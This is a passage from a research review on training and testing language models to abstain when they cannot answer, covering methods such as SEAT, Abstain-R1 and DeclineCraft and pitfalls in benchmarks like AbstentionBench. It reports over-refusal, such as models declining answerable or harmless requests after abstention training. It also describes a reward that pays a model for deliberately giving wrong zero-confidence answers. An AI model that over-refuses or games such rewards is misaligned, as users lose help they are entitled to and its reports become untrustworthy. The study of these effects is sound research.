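Adding abstention examples preserved much of the models' tendency to abstain, and the models still learned nearly all of the new facts. But these examples made up half of the data, which is a large share, and the results varied widely with the facts being learned. R-Tuning helped little, with abstention still at 19% or less. Shen and colleagues did not vary the share of abstention examples, so we can't tell from this experiment how many are needed.

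SEAT uses no abstention examples. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the model's weights, which limits how much training can change the model. It also replaces the name in each training question with an invented one and penalises the model if its response to the altered question differs from the original model's. For example, a model trained on the delivery address in one company's contract should still abstain when asked for the address of a company that doesn't exist. For Llama trained on contracts, the abstention rate was 81% with frozen weights alone, 63% with changed names alone and 95% with both.

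The models trained with SEAT also answered about 99% of well-known factual questions correctly, so they weren't declining everything. But these questions were as easy as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which makes them a weak test of over-abstention on facts the model has only partly learned. Models that had learned the contracts also declined over 90% of questions about the invented authors, and models that had learned the authors did the same for questions about the contracts. Abstention therefore persisted on questions from another source, but the original models already abstained, so this is still retention of existing behaviour.

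### Which ordinary examples affect abstention

Instead of adding examples, a builder could look for the ones that already shape abstention and change those. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this with 64,000 ordinary instruction examples and four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored each example *z* with an influence function:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*)

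Here *f* measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 chosen questions, and ℓ(*z*) is its training loss on the example. ∇ stands for how each changes with the model's weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight in training will increase abstention, and a negative score predicts a decrease.

One of the low-scoring examples was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the training response compared them anyway. This kind of example can teach a model to answer when it should admit ignorance, even though nobody wrote it with abstention in mind.

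The researchers took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. For each group, they retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight or replacing their responses with abstentions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples. Replacing the responses with abstentions worked much better. In the table, "declined" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and "justified" is the share of its abstentions that were right.

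| Responses replaced with abstentions | OLMo2 7B: declined | OLMo2 7B: justified | Gemma 3 4B: declined | Gemma 3 4B: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 77% | 42% | 73% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50% | 73% | 47% | 72% |
| 1,600 with the highest scores | 60% | 71% | 63% | 66% |
| 1,600 with the lowest scores | 63% | 68% | 49% | 72% |

These examples made up only 2.5% of the data, so choosing them well matters. But much of the effect was a general increase in abstention. OLMo2 7B chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 70% of questions both before and after the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten. The paper's figures imply that the share of answerable questions it declined rose from about 11% to 24%.

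Most of the 300 target questions had unknown answers or false premises, and abstention rose most for those two reasons. On questions that left out necessary information, rewriting the selected examples was no more reliable than rewriting random ones, and often less effective. Random rewriting produced smaller gains on the target reasons, but its gains were more even across all reasons. A builder who selects examples this way should therefore choose target questions that cover every important reason for abstaining.

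The selection did carry over between models. Luo and colleagues used scores from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting these generally still worked better than rewriting random ones. One small model could therefore score the data in place of a larger one, but this result doesn't show that abstention carries over to new questions.

### Contrast examples and the order of training

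Replacing responses with abstentions doesn't show a model when it should answer. Contrast examples, which closely resemble requests a model should decline but call for a normal response, can help. A question about a lecture Einstein supposedly gave in 1960, five years after his death, might have a contrast example about a real lecture from 1921. Without such examples, a model could learn to decline anything that mentions an obscure lecture. CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman, Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, includes contrast examples alongside several kinds of requests that models shouldn't fulfil.

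Contrast may also explain a result about models trained both to admit ignorance and to refuse unsafe requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the two kinds of training in different orders to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used CRaFT to teach the models to abstain on questions they couldn't answer, and safety training to teach them to refuse unsafe requests but not harmless ones. The table shows averages over the three models. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless requests that might sound unsafe, and their accuracy on MMLU.

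| Training | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 23% | 18% | 48% | 68% |
| Knowledge only | 50% | 10% | 41% | 61% | 67% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% | 11% | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% | 12% | 46% | 75% | 56% |
| Both shuffled together | 40% | 16% | 43% | 25% | 61% |

Knowledge training cut wrong answers by more than half but made the models abstain too often. Adding safety training afterward restored most of the lost right answers and raised wrong answers by only about a point. Practice at answering harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones may have made the models less likely to decline in general. When the knowledge training came last instead, the models refused three quarters of the harmless requests.

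Shuffling the knowledge and safety datasets together gave the fewest right answers on TriviaQA, and more wrong ones than training on them one after the other in either order. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B's right answers fell from 27% to 10% with shuffled data, but only to 24% with knowledge training followed by safety training. So mixing all the data into one run isn't always the best way to teach a model to abstain while keeping it useful.

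There is still little evidence for a particular order. Son and colleagues made the comparison to choose models whose hidden states they would study, and they tried only one shuffled mixture. They did not vary the share of each dataset or add ordinary instruction data, and either change might have made the mixture work better.

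## Testing whether the behaviour carried over

A high abstention rate in a new subject is weak evidence that the behaviour carried over if the test has no answerable questions. Some tests of R-Tuning and of training on unanswerable mathematics problems had none.

### A test procedure

Someone who wants to know whether abstention or calibration transferred can test it in six steps:

1. Before training, write down which changes the test will cover: subject, source, format, prompt wording or reason for abstaining. Include at least one test that changes only one of these.
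2. Hold out whole sources. A dataset is held out only if its questions come from a different website, exam or older dataset than the training questions, and if nobody used it to choose a threshold or a version of the model.
3. Pair the questions the model should decline with similar ones it should answer, and record which of those the original model gets right.
4. Give the same questions to the original model with a prompt that invites it to abstain. If possible, also test a model that had the same training without the abstention examples.
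5. Report accuracy, coverage (the share of questions answered), over-abstention, AUROC and ECE separately for each test set. If users of the model could apply post-hoc calibration, report ECE before and after it.
6. Read a sample of responses from every model to check the automatic grader.

Step 4 matters because prompting takes little effort and often works well. Kamiński and colleagues found that a one-line prompt beat their probes, even when they chose a better threshold for the probes afterward. They tried a range of thresholds on two models. At the best threshold tried, the probes chose correctly between answering and abstaining 60% of the time on one model and 55% on the other, compared with 64% and 61% for the prompt.

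One measure in step 5 can change while another stays the same. *Semantic Flip* (2026) describes a system that decides when a robot should decline a question about its surroundings. With a threshold of 0.3, the system caught 99% of the questions it should decline but let through only 17% of those it should answer. With a threshold of 0.7, it caught 65% and let through 78%. The AUROC was 0.81 at both thresholds, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the questions are ranked. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that the same applies when a threshold moves between datasets. If a test reports only how often a model declines, a shifted threshold can therefore look like a change in judgment.

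### How refusing more often can look like transfer

In this invented example, a test in a new subject has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Model A behaves like the original model, except that it also declines a random three quarters of the questions the original would have answered. Model B has learned something about which questions to decline.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
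| Unanswerable questions declined | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Answerable questions declined | 4 | 76 | 10 |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 80 | 20 | 78 |
| Answerable questions answered wrongly | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Coverage | 88% | 22% | 60% |
| Share of all answers given that are right | 45% | 45% | 65% |
| F1 for abstention | 32 | 63 | 78 |

A test with only unanswerable questions would make model A look like the best of the three. F1 is also misleading here, even though it is meant to account for over-abstention. Model A's score nearly doubles, and a model that declined every question would score 67. Error counts are misleading too, since model A gives only 24 wrong answers in total, compared with 96 for the original and 42 for model B. But the answers model A does give are no more likely to be right than the original's, because random refusals remove right and wrong answers in the same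 proportion.

Current models differ greatly in this kind of general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right option present and once with another wrong option in its place. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, about 5 on average. A test that used only the questions without a right option would mostly have measured each model's general caution.

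### What AbstentionBench found

*AbstentionBench* is one of the broadest tests of abstention. Its developers reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more by deleting the background information from problems in GSM8K, the mathematical parts of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The resulting 20 datasets cover six reasons for abstaining:

- nobody knows the answer
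- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context leaves out something necessary
- the user's intention is unclear

In the 2025 results, models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical cases. Size made little difference, as average abstention was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A single average over the benchmark would hide most of the variation between datasets, which is a reason to report each one separately.

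AbstentionBench also compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the ordinary versions of those models. The reasoning models recognised 24% fewer unanswerable questions on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science, where they were better at answering. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

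Later tests suggest that this loss is common but not universal. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models and found that the reasoning versions generally abstained worse, although four of the six pairs accounted for the result. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less when it reasoned for longer. *DeclineCraft* switched reasoning on and off in 13 models without changing their weights. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. With documents, the average barely changed, because six Qwen3 models improved by about 12 points and the other seven models declined by about as much.

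Newer models' scores on parts of AbstentionBench are still uneven. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that three models declined to answer in the benchmark's FreshQA, UMWP and BBQ sections. BBQ tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a text doesn't settle a question about people. The figures come from the May 2026 listings on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

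| Model | FreshQA (answers that change) | UMWP (mathematics) | BBQ (stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 62% | 96% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 51 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so small differences could be due to chance. AbstentionBench counts a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the answer changed after the tested models' training data ended. A newer model may know the new answer and should then give it, so unless someone updates the labels, a low FreshQA score may reflect recent knowledge rather than a failure to abstain.

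Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a related test of factual recall and hallucination, includes scores for the latest models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, although it has the highest accuracy, 68%.

### Abstain-R1 and its retest

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to say "I don't know" and explain what was missing. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples from 12 of the AbstentionBench datasets. They then used reinforcement learning on the altered mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable.

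The table shows how often the model declined questions before and after training.

| Test set | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% |
| Carnatic music (southern Indian classical music) | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% |
| MMLU | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% |
| PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure things) | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% |
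| SelfAware | 82% → 91% | not reported |

The first row isn't evidence of transfer to new sources, although its result is by far the most impressive. Abstain-Test draws on the same 12 datasets as the fine-tuning examples, and on held-out problems from the mathematics set used for reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues also used the mathematics part of the test to choose which fine-tuned version to keep.

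The other rows use sources that were not in the training data, and their results are mixed. On PopQA, the model declined many more unanswerable questions and only slightly more answerable ones, which is good evidence of transfer to a new source. On Carnatic music, the rates of declining answerable and unanswerable questions rose by similar amounts, so most of the change could be general caution. On MMLU, the model declined unanswerable questions about as often as before. The SelfAware result is hard to interpret without the answerable questions, especially since the original model already declined most of the unanswerable ones.

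Prompting achieved much of the improvement on Abstain-Test. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the original model's prompt, the model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones. Training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 49% to 57%, but a version trained without the unanswerable questions reached 68%. This suggests that learning to abstain left accuracy about 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

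*DeclineCraft*, published six months later, retested Abstain-R1 on a very different source, the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*. Its 700 answerable questions are based on pages as they stood in March 2025, and its 300 unanswerable ones are based on pages created later. The models could consult only the older pages. One unanswerable question asks how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

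*DeclineCraft* concludes that abstention training moved models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining but did not improve that trade-off. It bases this on the finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 and attempted more of the answerable ones.

That conclusion compares Abstain-R1 with the best of the other models, most of them much larger. Abstain-R1 looks slightly better when compared with its own starting model. Abstain-R1 used the prompt template from its training, and *DeclineCraft* also tried that template on the starting model.

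| Model and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Original, *DeclineCraft*'s usual prompt | 36% | not reported |
| Original, Abstain-R1's template | 76% | 76% |
| Abstain-R1, its own template | 88% | 73% |

The template alone accounts for 40 points of the 52-point rise in abstention. Training added the other 12 and lowered attempts by only 3 points. With the same template, the odds of declining an unanswerable question rose from about 10 to about 19 times the odds of declining an answerable one. So training seems to have made the model better at choosing which questions to decline, even on a new subject and with retrieved documents that it had never trained with. But the improvement is much smaller than a comparison without the template would suggest.

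The Trust-Align models look more like model A in the invented example. The 7-billion-parameter version over-abstained as heavily as the 3-billion-parameter one, attempting only 43% of the answerable questions. On the answerable questions that the smaller version declined, the original model had scored 43%, not far below the 49% it scored on all answerable questions. Trust-Align therefore declined many questions that the original model could answer. Its answers were about as accurate as the original's, at 52% compared with 50%.

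This test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to answer only from the supplied documents, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. A prompt can restrict models in the same way. When *DeclineCraft* told six other models to use only one retrieved passage, they declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When a prompt let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

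### Abstention caused by an "Unknown" option

Offering "Unknown" as a possible answer can make a model abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* gave three 2026 models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 35% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

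The researchers then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, while guessing would get 50%. If the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about a third of the answers, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. So the option caused some mistaken abstentions, but many of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

The effect was strongest in small models trained to follow instructions, the kind that most abstention studies use. A model trained with an "Unknown" option might therefore seem to carry its abstention over to any test that offers one. Running the answerable questions with and without the option would show how much of the abstention depends on it. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their multiple-choice tests by removing the "I don't know" option.

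### Other differences that can pass for effects of the data

Two studies that use different training data usually differ in other ways too, and any of these could explain their results.

**Rewards.** *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows how much the reward can matter when the data and the starting model stay the same. It tested versions of the reward used by Damani and colleagues with different weights *k* on the Brier term:

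*c* − *k*(*q* − *c*)²

If the model states its true chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 1 this is *p*², which is never negative. With *k* = 2 it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns zero, so the reward with *k* = 2 encourages the model to give up on questions it would probably get wrong.

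The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight reduced accuracy from 51% to zero on the easiest group in a set of difficult mathematics problems. Rewards that don't encourage giving up also differed in how overconfident or underconfident they left the model. The study tested only models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

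Abstention rewards have a similar effect. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, their model declined 82% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, up from 68%, but also 36% of the answerable ones, up from 20%. Someone who saw only the first increase might attribute it to better data.

In *DeclineCraft*, larger models answered more accurately but were not clearly better at abstaining. Higher accuracy can also make calibration look better without any change in the model's confidence. If a model always gives 80% confidence and gets 60% of answers right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. A larger model with the same constant confidence but 75% accuracy has an ECE of 0.05, though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

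**Graders.** AbstentionBench used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to decide whether a response was an abstention. This grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and it is still the default in the version of AbstentionBench in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a model whose abstention rate rises from 10% to 80% will appear to go from 20% to 73%, a gain of 53 points instead of 70. The errors may also differ between models. A grader can easily recognise a trained model's fixed "I don't know" but may miss the original model's more varied ways of expressing doubt, which would exaggerate the effect of training.

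Some results also depend on how abstention is defined. Some models answered the question about copper horse armour by saying that no such item exists. *DeclineCraft* doesn't count this as abstention, because the model can't know that the item wasn't added later. Counting such answers as abstentions changed the paper's findings about reasoning but not those about retrieved documents.

Unanswerable questions may be recognisable from their wording alone. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), removing a robot's camera images barely changed the scores of fine-tuned models that seemed to have learned when the images didn't contain the answer. Simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well. A builder can check for this by training a word-based classifier on the test questions. For *DeclineCraft*, such a classifier had an AUROC of only 0.57 after the developers removed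 the names of game items, so the phrasing was a weak clue to which questions were unanswerable.

**Shared sources.** Many popular question sets draw on Wikipedia, including most of the sets used to train and test EliCal in HonestyBench, so a test set with a different name may still share a source with the training data. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and AbstentionBench includes versions of SQuAD, GSM8K and MMLU, so neither is fully held out for a model trained on those sets. Tests that differ more from the training data can give very different results. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found little transfer from TimeQA to MMLU.

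Writing questions from pages newer than the model's training data avoids much of this overlap, but developers still need to check that the model hasn't seen the pages. *DeclineCraft* checked this by asking models its unanswerable questions without giving them any documents. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ended in June 2024, scored 20%, probably by guessing from older rules of the game. No other model scored higher, so there was no sign that any had learned the new pages.
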